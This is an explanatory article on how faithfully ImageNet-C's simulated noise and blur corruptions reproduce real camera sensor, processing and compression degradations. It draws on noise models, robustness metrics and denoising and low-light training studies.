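# How faithfully simulated image corruptions reproduce real camera, sensor and compression degradations

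## How do cameras degrade pictures, and how do benchmarks imitate them?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "toucan" or "lighthouse", to a picture. Researchers commonly train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, most of them reasonably sharp and well exposed. Everyday pictures are often worse, for example because the phone shook or a messaging service shrank the file, and a classifier that does well on ImageNet may fail on them.

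Collecting and labelling bad photographs is slow, so most tests of this weakness use a program to degrade good ones. A *simulated corruption* is a fault that a program computes and applies to a finished digital image. A *captured degradation* is a fault that arose while someone was taking, processing, storing or sending a real picture. Simulation gives the tester the correct label, the undamaged original and full control over the strength of the fault. But because of how cameras make pictures, the simulated fault may differ from the one a camera would have produced.

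### From scene to file

Suppose someone photographs a dog in a dim kitchen with a phone. Steam or smoke can scatter the light before it reaches the camera, as fog does outdoors, and wash out the contrast. The lens focuses at one distance, so anything nearer or farther has defocus blur. The amount of blur depends on the object's distance and on the aperture, the opening of the lens. Less light reaches the edges of the sensor than its centre, which darkens the corners.

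*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the three camera settings that control exposure. Each can brighten a picture, but with a side effect. A wider aperture narrows the zone of sharp focus, a slower shutter adds motion blur when things move, and a higher ISO amplifies noise along with the sensor's signal. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so photographing a moving subject in dim light means choosing between more blur and more noise. If too much light reaches a pixel, it fills up and records its maximum value, and the detail there can't be recovered.

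Photons arrive at random. A pixel that should receive $N$ of them on average receives a number that varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, and this variation is shot noise. It amounts to 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100 photons, which is why dim pictures look grainy. Phones have it worse than larger cameras. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, put the light that a phone's small aperture collects at roughly a hundredth of what a typical digital SLR takes in, and by the square-root rule that makes the relative shot noise about ten times larger. The sensor's electronics add read noise, which is there whether or not any light is. Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, write the variance of the noise at a pixel as

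$$\sigma^2 = A + Bu,$$

where $u$ is the intensity that a noiseless sensor would have recorded and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The term $Bu$ reflects photon counting and $A$ the electronics. At this stage the noise at one pixel is unrelated to the noise at the next.

The camera reads these values out as a RAW image, which is roughly proportional to the light received. A RAW image has only one colour per pixel, because a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the sensor. It also contains "hot" pixels whose values are always high, dead pixels that give no signal, and a small positive offset that is present even in total darkness. The camera subtracts the offset, fills in the bad pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, which also amplifies any noise there.

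The image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that makes a viewable picture out of the RAW image, takes over from here. Its steps do not have a fixed order. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes a design that removes noise from the RAW image before anything else, *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists denoising after the colour mosaic has been filled in, and Delbracio and colleagues draw it near the end. The steps themselves are fairly standard, and each can leave a mark:

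- Demosaicing estimates the two colours that each pixel did not measure. Two thirds of the colour values in the photograph are therefore guesses from neighbouring pixels, and around fine patterns the guesses can produce false colours. The step also spreads each pixel's noise to its neighbours, so single-pixel grain turns into small blotches.
- White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors so that grey objects look grey. A wrong guess about the kitchen lamp tints the whole picture. Even a right guess enlarges the noise, and by a different amount in each channel.
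- Denoising smooths away grain. If it is too strong, it takes the dog's fur with it; if too weak, blotches remain.
- Colour correction converts the sensor's own colours into a standard colour space, mixing the channels and their noise. Manufacturers then adjust the colours to taste.
- The tone curve squeezes the sensor's range of 1,024 to 16,384 levels into the 256 of an ordinary picture file, and brightens the shadows as it does so.

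The tone curve changes noise a good deal. A common approximation raises each value to the power 1/2.2. This curve is steepest near black, so the same small error in a RAW value comes out about eight times larger at 1% of full brightness than at 50%. Bammey and colleagues traced the noise of a Canon camera through every step and found that after the tone curve, noise no longer rises steadily with brightness as it does in the RAW image. The tone curve produces an sRGB image, a finished colour picture on a non-linear brightness scale.

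Phones usually add a further stage in software, which aligns and merges a rapid burst of frames. Averaging $n$ identical exposures would cut the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but subjects can move between frames. Google's HDR+ software, which merges two to eight frames, compares them tile by tile and relies mainly on a single frame wherever they disagree. According to Delbracio and colleagues, this can leave more noise in some parts of a picture than in others, and bad alignment can leave ghosts along moving edges.

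The last step is compression, usually JPEG. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their weights. Rounding removes much of the finest detail and so lowers the noise, as Bammey and colleagues measured. It can also leave visible edges between blocks. The remaining noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) names compression as a frequent cause of spatially correlated noise in sRGB images.

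### ImageNet-C

The standard simulated test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 programmed corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), which produced 75 corrupted copies of the whole validation set. Where possible, the program varies the corruption from picture to picture, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example.

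| Group | Corruptions | Where a real counterpart would arise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Sensor; bit errors for impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Lens; glass in front of the camera; movement during the exposure |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Scene; ice on the lens or a window; daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting for contrast; enlargement of a small picture for pixelation; file compression for JPEG |

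The elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, has no obvious source in a camera. The grouping of corruptions is loose in other places too. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), for example, lists brightness under digital faults.

Scoring starts from $E^f_{s,c}$, the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network for image recognition, and then average over the 15 corruptions:

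$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

The average is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, has a corruption error of 57% for brightness, which means it makes 57% as many mistakes as AlexNet on those pictures, not that it mislabels 57% of them.

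A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on clean pictures before dividing, so it measures how far accuracy falls. The two scores can rank networks differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, much better than AlexNet's 100%, but a relative mCE of 105%. ResNet-50 was right more often on damaged pictures because it was more accurate to begin with, but damage reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

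Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, because a network can memorise particular faults. Two training methods that alter images in other ways became the usual means of making classifiers more robust. AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) sends each training photograph through several random chains of simple operations such as rotation, none of which overlap with ImageNet-C, and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the classifier when its predictions for the original and two such blends disagree. DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), passes clean photographs through a network that normally outputs a picture similar to its input, while randomly distorting the network's weights and internal signals. The classifier then trains on both the distorted and the clean pictures.

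### A fault added last

A camera processes a fault along with the picture, whereas ImageNet-C adds the fault to a picture that some camera has already finished. Write $r$ for the RAW image that a faultless capture would have produced, $d$ for a fault at the sensor, $c$ for a simulated corruption, and $P$ for everything the ISP and the file encoder do. Then

$$\text{captured} = P(d(r)), \qquad \text{simulated} = c(P(r)).$$

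The two would agree if $c$ reproduced the effect of $d$ after processing. This is hard for a simple formula to do, because $P$ changes the brightness scale nonlinearly, mixes neighbouring pixels and discards information. $P$ also changes with the fault. In the dim kitchen, the camera raises the ISO, and many denoisers smooth more at high ISO. Real sensor noise therefore appears in the file as faint blotches and smeared fur, while the specks that a program adds to a finished picture are not denoised.

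Simulated noise is also added after the image has been shrunk, so it stays at full strength, whereas shrinking reduces the noise already in a camera's picture. The released code takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 255, according to PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* page. When software averages a photograph 3,000 pixels high down to 224, each remaining pixel combines a block of camera pixels about 13 on a side, and noise that was independent between pixels would shrink by the same factor of 13.

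The benchmark also applies only one fault at a time, apart from the light JPEG compression that Hendrycks and Dietterich used when saving every picture. The kitchen photograph could have blur, leftover noise, smoothing and an orange tint all at once, and these faults would be linked, since a longer exposure reduces noise but adds blur.

The mismatch in order varies across the 15 corruptions. It is greatest for faults that arise in front of the lens or at the sensor. Pixelation and JPEG compression can realistically come last, because people do enlarge and recompress finished pictures, though the simulations may be wrong in other ways. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that defocus depends on aperture and depth, motion blur depends on movement and shutter time, and the smoothing that an ISP introduces is often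 uniform across the picture. All three look like blur, but a model that copes with one may fail on another.

One remedy is to add the fault earlier, to the RAW image. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) notes that earlier robustness benchmarks mostly work on rendered sRGB data, and offers a set of corruptions for RAW images instead. This adds sensor faults at the stage where they occur, but it leaves out ISP faults, such as a wrong white balance, and the faults are still simulated. Baek and colleagues went further and took new photographs with a real camera under varied light and settings.

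### Three meanings of "faithful"

People who call a simulation realistic may mean any of three things. A *statistical match* means that simulated and captured faults have the same measurable pixel properties, such as the amount of noise at each brightness and its correlation between neighbouring pixels. An *error match* means that both reduce a given model's accuracy by about the same amount. A *ranking match* means that a set of models ranks in the same order under both.

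An invented example shows how the last two can differ. Three classifiers label clean pictures, pictures with simulated noise, and noisy photographs from two cameras, P and Q. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Classifier | Clean | Simulated noise | Camera P | Camera Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 71 | 58 |
| B | 77 | 57 | 66 | 59 |
| C | 74 | 54 | 62 | 56 |

For camera P, the simulation ranks the classifiers correctly but overstates the damage. It lowers each classifier's score by 20 points, while the real camera lowers them by 9 to 12. For camera Q, the simulation predicts every score to within two points but ranks the wrong classifier first. Neither result shows whether the simulated noise resembles the noise of either camera. A crude simulation can lower scores by the right amount by chance, or because someone tuned its strength to match.

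If simulated and real images matched in every statistical property of their pixels, classifiers would have the same error rates and the same ranking on both. In practice researchers compare only a handful of properties, and a classifier may be sensitive to one they didn't measure. Someone choosing between classifiers needs the ranking to match, while someone deciding whether a classifier is good enough to use needs the error to match. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 real blurry photographs to check the simulated blurs of ImageNet-C. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) judges those blurs favourably because models rank in a similar order on both sets, which is evidence only for a ranking match.

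To express how strongly a fault has altered a picture, engineers often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It needs a clean reference $x$ to compare with the degraded image $y$:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary file, and $n$ is the number of values compared. PSNR is expressed in decibels, and a higher value means the picture is closer to the reference. A typical error of 25.5 brightness levels, a tenth of the range, gives 20 dB, and halving the error adds about 6 dB. PSNR measures the size of the error but not its form. Random grain with a standard deviation of 25.5 levels scores 20 dB, and so does a picture that is uniformly 25.5 levels too bright, although the two look very different. Equal PSNR is therefore a weak form of statistical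 match. As Becker and colleagues point out, PSNR also can't be computed for most naturally degraded photographs, because no clean version exists for comparison.

### Why correlated scores can mislead

In the invented table, the order is A, B, C under simulated noise, for camera P and on clean pictures. The match between simulated noise and camera P is therefore poor evidence for the simulation, since the order on clean pictures matches camera P's equally well.

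The same problem arises with real data, because better models tend to do better on every test. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One test set was ImageNetV2, a new collection of ordinary photographs gathered to imitate the original. Among the 78 models with no added robustness measures, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Any two tests that follow clean accuracy this closely will correlate across models, even if the faults in their images are unrelated.

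The usual correction is *effective robustness*: accuracy on degraded images above what a model's accuracy on clean images would predict. Taori and colleagues fit a curve $\beta$ through the ordinary models and define

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the harder one. The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are on the logit scale, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches out the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

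In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the harder test but loses far more accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary models lose 0.8 on the logit scale. The curve then predicts about 64% for the first model and 80% for the second, so their effective robustness is +11 and −4 percentage points.

With this correction, much of the apparent agreement between tests can disappear. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This suggests that training a model to withstand corruptions doesn't make it more robust in general. But the pictures in ImageNetV2 are not especially degraded, so we can't tell from this correlation whether simulated blur predicts real blur.

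Effective robustness has a weakness too, because a model can gain it by getting worse on clean pictures. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained against perturbations designed to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hard frames than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy on the harder test with and without the treatment, and a useful treatment should raise both measures.

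The choice of clean test also matters when models learned from different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but the result reversed when the clean test was drawn from YFCC. Shi and colleagues removed most of the difference by predicting the score on the harder test from both clean scores. The problem is smaller for AugMix and DeepAugment, because the hardened classifier and its ordinary counterpart usually start from the same ImageNet photographs.

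## How does real sensor noise, especially in low light, differ from added noise?

Three of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions are types of noise. Noise is the easiest corruption in the benchmark to check against a real camera, since anyone can photograph a test chart a hundred times and measure how much each pixel varies.

### The ImageNet-C recipes

All three noise programs take a finished picture and rescale its pixel values to between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The rescaled values, written $y$ below, are still on the tone curve's non-linear scale.

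For Gaussian noise, the program adds an independent random number from a bell curve centred on zero to every red, green and blue value. YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains an adapted copy of the released code, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for the five severities. Small pictures get weaker noise at the same severity levels, with a maximum of 0.10 at 32 pixels. The program then clips every result to the range from 0 to 1, which turns shadows grey at high severities. In a dark region with the value 0.12, more than a third of the values fall below zero at severity 5, and setting them to zero raises the region's average to about 0.22.

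For shot noise, the program treats $y$ as if it were an amount of light. It sets the average photon count for a white pixel to $c$, draws a random count from the Poisson distribution with mean $cy$, and divides that count by $c$. The result has variance $y/c$, so a smaller $c$ makes a noisier picture.

Impulse noise replaces randomly chosen colour values with 0 or 1. Hot and dead pixels look similar in a RAW image, but they stay in the same place from one picture to the next, and the camera normally repairs them.

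### Noise in the RAW image

With the light level $L$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and with $a$ for the shot-noise constant and $b$ for the read-noise constant, the RAW noise formula from Bammey and colleagues reads

$$\sigma_L^2 = aL + b.$$

Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, derive the two constants from the order of events in the sensor. A pixel receives $u$ photons and turns them into a voltage with efficiency $\alpha$. The readout circuit adds noise $n_d$. An amplifier multiplies everything so far by the gain $g$, and later stages add further noise $n_r$. The recorded value is therefore

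$$x = g(\alpha u + n_d) + n_r,$$

and since the variance of a photon count equals its mean,

$$a = g\alpha, \qquad b = g^2\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_r^2,$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of $n_d$ and $n_r$. A photographer who raises the ISO raises $g$. Doubling the gain doubles $a$ and quadruples the part of $b$ that arises before the amplifier, so one camera has a different pair of constants at every ISO setting.

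The formula fits well. Yoshimura and colleagues photographed a colour chart in bursts of 100 frames at three gains and computed each pixel's mean and variance over time. At each gain, a straight line relating variance to mean accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the variances. The noise departed from a bell curve only in very dark pixels, mainly because those pixels took so few distinct values.

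In *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured a small Basler machine-vision camera with its gain set to zero. They found $a = 0.0001$ and read noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009, so $b = 0.0009^2$. This value of $a$ corresponds to about 10,000 detected photons in a pixel that is just reaching white.

### What the tone curve does to it

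Suppose this camera's noise passes through the tone curve $y = L^{1/2.2}$. A small error in $L$ comes out multiplied by the slope of the curve at that point, so

$$\sigma_y \approx \frac{1}{2.2}\, L^{\frac{1}{2.2}-1}\sqrt{aL+b}.$$

At half of full light, $L = 0.5$, the RAW noise is 0.0071 and the slope is 0.66, which gives $\sigma_y = 0.0047$. In a shadow at $L = 0.01$, the RAW noise is only 0.0013, but the slope is 5.6 and $\sigma_y$ comes to 0.0075. The shadow had a fifth as much noise in the RAW image and has 1.6 times as much in the finished picture. (The approximation fails very close to black, where this curve becomes infinitely steep and real ones do not.)

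Most of the extra noise in the shadow is read noise. Shot noise in the RAW image grows as $\sqrt{L}$, but the slope of the tone curve falls at nearly the same rate, so shot noise alone would be nearly even across the picture, at 0.0047 at the brighter level and 0.0056 in the shadow. Read noise is the same at every light level before the tone curve, and the curve magnifies it where the picture is darkest.

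In the finished picture, the two pixels have the values 0.73 and 0.12. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise adds the same amount of noise to both, apart from clipping. Its shot noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{y/c}$, which is 2.4 times larger for the bright pixel at every severity. This reverses the camera's relation between noise and brightness, so plain Gaussian noise is closer to this camera. The error arises because ImageNet-C draws photon counts from the encoded pixel values. Albumentations, a software library for altering training images, avoids it by converting the picture to linear light with a gamma of 2.2, drawing the counts there and converting back. However, it still draws noise independently for each pixel and colour, and noise isn't independent after camera processing.

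### From grain to blotches

Demosaicing is the first step that correlates noise between neighbouring pixels. The simplest method fills in a missing green value with the average of the four green pixels around it. If those four have independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the filled-in value has noise of standard deviation $\sigma/2$, with a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each of the four. The green channel then alternates between more and less noisy pixels. Practical methods follow edges and are harder to analyse, but they also compute missing values from noisy neighbours.

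Denoising unevenly removes much of the remaining noise. An algorithm can average freely across a blank wall, but on fur or grass it has to separate noise from real texture. The leftover noise therefore depends on the picture's content as well as its brightness, so no formula based on single pixel values can reproduce it.

Downsizing an image reduces its noise by an amount that depends on how correlated the noise is between neighboring pixels. When software averages each block of 13 by 13 pixels into one, only independent noise falls by the full factor of 13. Noise in blotches three pixels wide falls by a factor of about 4, because each block holds about 19 blotches instead of 169 independent pixels. Even so, little noise may remain. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) examined pictures from a camera on a small self-driving vehicle in an indoor laboratory.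 It estimated that the noise left after processing and downsizing had a standard deviation of less than half of one brightness level, and it left noise out of its standard simulation.

### A more camera-like noise for finished pictures

Can someone who has only finished pictures add better noise to them? Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tried this because they found the ImageNet-C corruptions lacking in realism. They studied segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, for instance as road, car or pedestrian. Their noise has a luminance part $N_{\text{lum}}$, which shifts the three colour values of a pixel together, and a chrominance part $N_{\text{chrom}}$, which shifts each separately. A weight $w_s$ sets the severity:

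$$y_{\text{noisy}} = \log_2\!\left(2^{y} + w_s\,(N_{\text{lum}} + N_{\text{chrom}})\right).$$

The logarithm here acts as a tone curve. It is twice as steep at black as at white, so weak noise comes out twice as strong in the darkest areas as in the brightest. For the two pixels in the Basler example, the formula makes the darker one about 1.5 times as noisy as the brighter one, close to the 1.6 calculated from the measured constants. Sharing part of the noise between colours is also an improvement, since colour correction mixes the channels, but the noise in neighbouring pixels remains independent.

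Kamann and Rother added this noise and several ImageNet-C noises to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. They scored networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages over classes. The results below are for DeepLabv3+ with its strongest backbone, Xception-71, and average the first three severity levels. Speckle is an extra ImageNet-C corruption whose noise grows in proportion to brightness.

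| Noise | Average signal-to-noise ratio | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.6 |
| Impulse | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Gaussian | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Shot | 10.7 | 19.4 |
| Speckle | 13.8 | 41.2 |
| Kamann and Rother's | 17.8 | 50.2 |

Kamann and Rother's realistic noise was weaker than Gaussian noise at every severity. The mIoU scores rise in exactly the order of the signal-to-noise ratio, and a higher ratio means weaker noise. The difference in mIoU could therefore come entirely from the amount of noise. The experiment doesn't show that networks cope better with realistic noise, and it gives no evidence for or against an error match.

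Gaussian noise is more useful for predicting how the networks rank. Across the 12 that Kamann and Rother tested, the rank correlation between scores under Gaussian noise and under their camera-like noise is about 0.8. Clean accuracy can't explain this, because its rank correlation with the Gaussian scores is only about 0.1. GSCNN, which had the best clean score, came last under Gaussian noise. But DilatedNet ranked second under Gaussian noise and sixth under the camera-like noise. Removing the module that processes the picture at several scales raised the Xception-71 network's score under Gaussian noise from 14.9 to 18.5 but lowered it under the camera-like noise from 50.2 to 44.7. The difference in noise strength may again explain part of this, since the change also lowered the clean score by 4.7 points, and clean performance matters more when noise is weak. Both noises are simulated, so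 a high correlation between them doesn't show whether either predicts the ranking on real noisy photographs.

### Evidence from denoising

Denoising networks are a sensitive test of simulated noise because they learn what noise looks like from their training images. If real noise looks different, they leave it in or remove detail along with it. *Pseudo-ISP* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained on one specific kind of noise usually overfit to it and perform far worse on real photographs.

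Two benchmarks supply real noise with clean references. DND has 50 pairs of noisy and clean pictures from four cameras, and researchers must submit their results to a server because the clean versions are secret. SIDD has photographs from five smartphones under three lighting conditions. Cao and colleagues list these PSNR scores, in decibels, for finished colour pictures:

| Method | Basis | DND | SIDD |
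|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | None | 33.9 | 28.7 |
| BM3D | Designed for Gaussian noise | 34.5 | 30.9 |
| CBDNet | Simulated sensor noise and camera processing | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| RIDNet | Real pairs from SIDD | 39.3 | 38.7 |

BM3D, a respected classical method, beats a slight blur by 0.6 dB on DND. It is older than the networks and learns nothing from examples, so its noise assumption is only one possible reason it trails them. CBDNet, which trained with simulated camera noise, did well on DND but scored more than 5 dB below RIDNet on SIDD's phone pictures. RIDNet had the advantage of training on pictures from the same phones.

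In *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021) kept the network and training procedure fixed, changed only the synthetic noise, and tested on real RAW images. Many phones write an estimate of their own $a$ and $b$ into each RAW file, and earlier researchers had relied on those estimates. Zhang and colleagues measured the constants themselves on three phone models and got very different values. For the Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge, training with the phone's estimates gave 34.6 dB and training with the measured values gave 45.4 dB. The gain was 12 dB for the iPhone 7 and 10 dB for the Google Pixel. The formula was the same each time, so errors in $a$ and $b$ had caused the whole loss. The correction also overturned a published conclusion that neural networks trained to imitate noise do better than the physical formula.

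In very dark pictures the formula is no longer enough, because the sensor's own noise dominates and has structure. Whole rows become brighter or darker together, and some pixels deviate in a fixed pattern. To capture this, Zhang and colleagues took pictures in a completely dark room and added noise from them to clean images in two ways. One method drew each pixel's noise separately from the recorded values, which scrambled its arrangement. The other copied whole patches, aligned with the colour mosaic. For a Sony A7S II at normal exposure, both methods scored 53.9 dB. At the darkest setting, where the camera received about a two-hundredth of the reference exposure, patches scored 44.4 dB and scrambled pixels 42.6 dB. The two methods would produce the same histogram of noise values, so matching the histogram is too weak a test for low light.

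More realistic noise doesn't always help this much. Rim and colleagues trained a network to remove motion blur and tested it on real blurred photographs. Simulated training pictures without noise gave 30.2 dB, and adding simple Gaussian noise to the finished pictures raised this to 31.8 dB. Adding sensor noise to the RAW image instead, and then simulating the camera's processing, gave 32.1 dB, so the simple noise had already brought most of the benefit. Training on real blurred pictures gave 32.5 dB. Compared with plain Gaussian noise, noise and processing modelled on a Sony A7R III improved results on photographs from that camera but lowered them by 0.9 dB on photographs from a different one.

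There is also a way to reuse a Gaussian denoiser on real RAW images, which is to change the image so that its noise fits the denoiser. The generalised Anscombe transform,

$$T(L) = \frac{2}{a}\sqrt{aL + \tfrac{3}{8}a^2 + b},$$

is a square-root curve that gives shot and read noise nearly the same variance at every brightness. The user applies it, runs the denoiser and reverses the transform. Its weakness is again the need for correct constants, which someone with a single photograph has to estimate from flat areas of the picture. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RPG-VST*, tested this on 320 picture blocks from SIDD. With the usual estimate of $a$ and $b$, the transform made 44 blocks more than 1 dB worse than no transform at all for one of their two denoisers. An estimate that gives less weight to outlying measurements cut this to 7 and raised the average from 48.4 to 50.2 dB. On a set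 of very dark pictures it hardly helped. There, the other denoiser had 109 such failures out of 240 with either estimate, and the average score was about 21 dB.

### Why a darkened picture is not a dark photograph

Darkening a finished daytime picture is the simplest way to imitate night, but it doesn't reproduce the lower signal-to-noise ratio of a real dark scene. In the Basler example, the signal at $L = 0.5$ is about 70 times as large as its noise. Dividing the picture's linear brightness by 50 divides both the signal and the noise by 50, so the ratio is still 70, and a network that could turn the brightness back up would recover nearly all the information in the original. A real scene with a fiftieth of the light sends a fiftieth of the photons, so the signal is only about 7 times as large as the noise.

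Cameras compensate for low light by raising the gain. In the dark scene, a fifty-fold gain returns the pixel to $L = 0.5$, but the signal-to-noise ratio still can't exceed 10, the limit set by shot noise alone. Many real low-light photographs therefore have normal brightness, with either strong noise or the smearing left by a denoiser. A bright picture with ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise resembles the noisy ones in that respect, and Hendrycks and Dietterich mention low light as a setting where such noise can appear.

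Darkening a finished picture can also distort its colours. Suppose an orange object has RAW-like linear values of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 for red, green and blue. Dimming the light reduces all three by the same factor, so red stays at twice green and eight times blue. If a program instead subtracts 0.2 from each encoded value, the linear values become about 0.18, 0.06 and 0.002. Red is now about three times green and a hundred times blue, which would not happen to this object at any light level. Yoshimura and colleagues make this objection to brightness and contrast changes on finished pictures in general.

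Real darkness also shifts colours. Household lamps give off little blue light, so white balance amplifies noise most in the blue channel. A wrong white balance, or any other change to the whole frame, may affect a network more than grain does. Elmquist and colleagues compared rendered and real scenes by the responses of vision networks and found that large-scale changes in colour and scene had far more effect than local artifacts. They single out white balance and automatic exposure as parts of the camera worth simulating.

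### Training for the dark in RAW

Rawgment, the method that Yoshimura and colleagues developed at Sony, makes its alterations to the RAW image and corrects the noise before any tone curve. Suppose the aim is to simulate a fraction $p$ of the original light at the same gain. Multiplying the RAW values by $p$ gives the right brightness but too little noise, because it multiplies the shot noise by $p$ when fewer photons would reduce it only by $\sqrt{p}$, and it shrinks the read noise, which ought to stay the same. At constant gain, their correction amounts to adding Gaussian noise with the missing variance:

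$$\sigma_{\text{add}}^2 = p(1-p)\,aL + (1-p^2)\,b.$$

With $L = 0.5$ and $p = 1/50$, the total noise is 0.0013, the same value the camera formula gives for $L = 0.01$. Earlier methods treated the bright original as noise-free. This has little effect at $p = 1/50$, where the original's noise contributes about 1% of the final variance, but at $p = 1/2$ that noise contributes half. Yoshimura and colleagues saw the same pattern in photographs of a colour chart, where ignoring the existing noise worked for strong darkening but failed for mild darkening.

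Simulated blur needs a similar correction, because averaging neighbouring pixels to imitate a shaken camera also smooths out the read noise. In a real photograph, the circuits add read noise after the movement has blurred the light.

To test the method, Yoshimura and colleagues trained a network to detect people in images. The 18,880 training images mostly showed ordinary, well-lit scenes. The 2,800 test images were real photographs of extremely dark or extremely high-contrast scenes, about half of them with strong camera shake. In many of them, people were so hard to see that annotators had to adjust each image's processing by hand, sometimes several times, before they could draw boxes around them. The score is average precision, which penalises both missed people and false alarms. All versions below used random changes of colour, brightness and blur in training.

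| Camera processing | Changes made | Noise correction | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gamma curve only | After processing | No | 20.4 |
| Fixed gamma curve only | Before processing | No | 43.3 |
| Fixed gamma curve only | Before processing | Yes | 45.3 |
| Tone curve trained with the detector | Before processing | No | 43.8 |
| Tone curve trained with the detector | Before processing | Yes | 48.3 |
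| Full ISP tuned by experts | After processing | No | 46.8 |

Yoshimura and colleagues say their method doubles accuracy, from 20.4 to 45.3, but the baseline for that claim is weak. It uses a bare gamma curve, and they had tuned its augmentation strength for the full ISP. The best RAW version gained 1.5 points over ordinary augmentation of the full ISP's output. The fairest test would combine RAW augmentation with the full ISP, but their hardware did not allow it.

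Within the RAW versions, correcting the noise added 2.0 points with the fixed curve and 4.5 with the trained one. Correcting it for changes in brightness but not for blur raised the fixed-curve score only from 43.3, without correction, to 43.4. These gains are evidence that more realistic noise can make better training data for real darkness, though they come from one detector design and one sensor that Sony built in-house. Yoshimura and colleagues did not test whether several detectors rank in the same order on simulated and real dark images. For classifiers, the photographs that Baek and colleagues took under varied light and camera settings make such a comparison possible.

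## How does real motion blur and lens blur differ from simulated blur?

In a real camera, blur mixes light that would otherwise reach separate pixels. The lens spreads the light from each point of the scene, and any movement during the exposure spreads it further across the sensor. ImageNet-C applies its four blurs, like its noise, to finished images, so they mix pixel values that clipping, read noise and the tone curve have already altered.

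### Four recipes

YAMLE's copy of the code has these settings for pictures of the usual ImageNet size:

| Blur | What the program does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | Averages each pixel's surroundings over a disk | Radius 3 pixels | Radius 10 pixels |
| Motion | Averages along a straight line, with most weight in the middle | Line of 21 pixels, standard deviation 3 | Line of 41 pixels, standard deviation 15 |
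| Zoom | Averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself | Up to 10% larger | Up to 30% larger |
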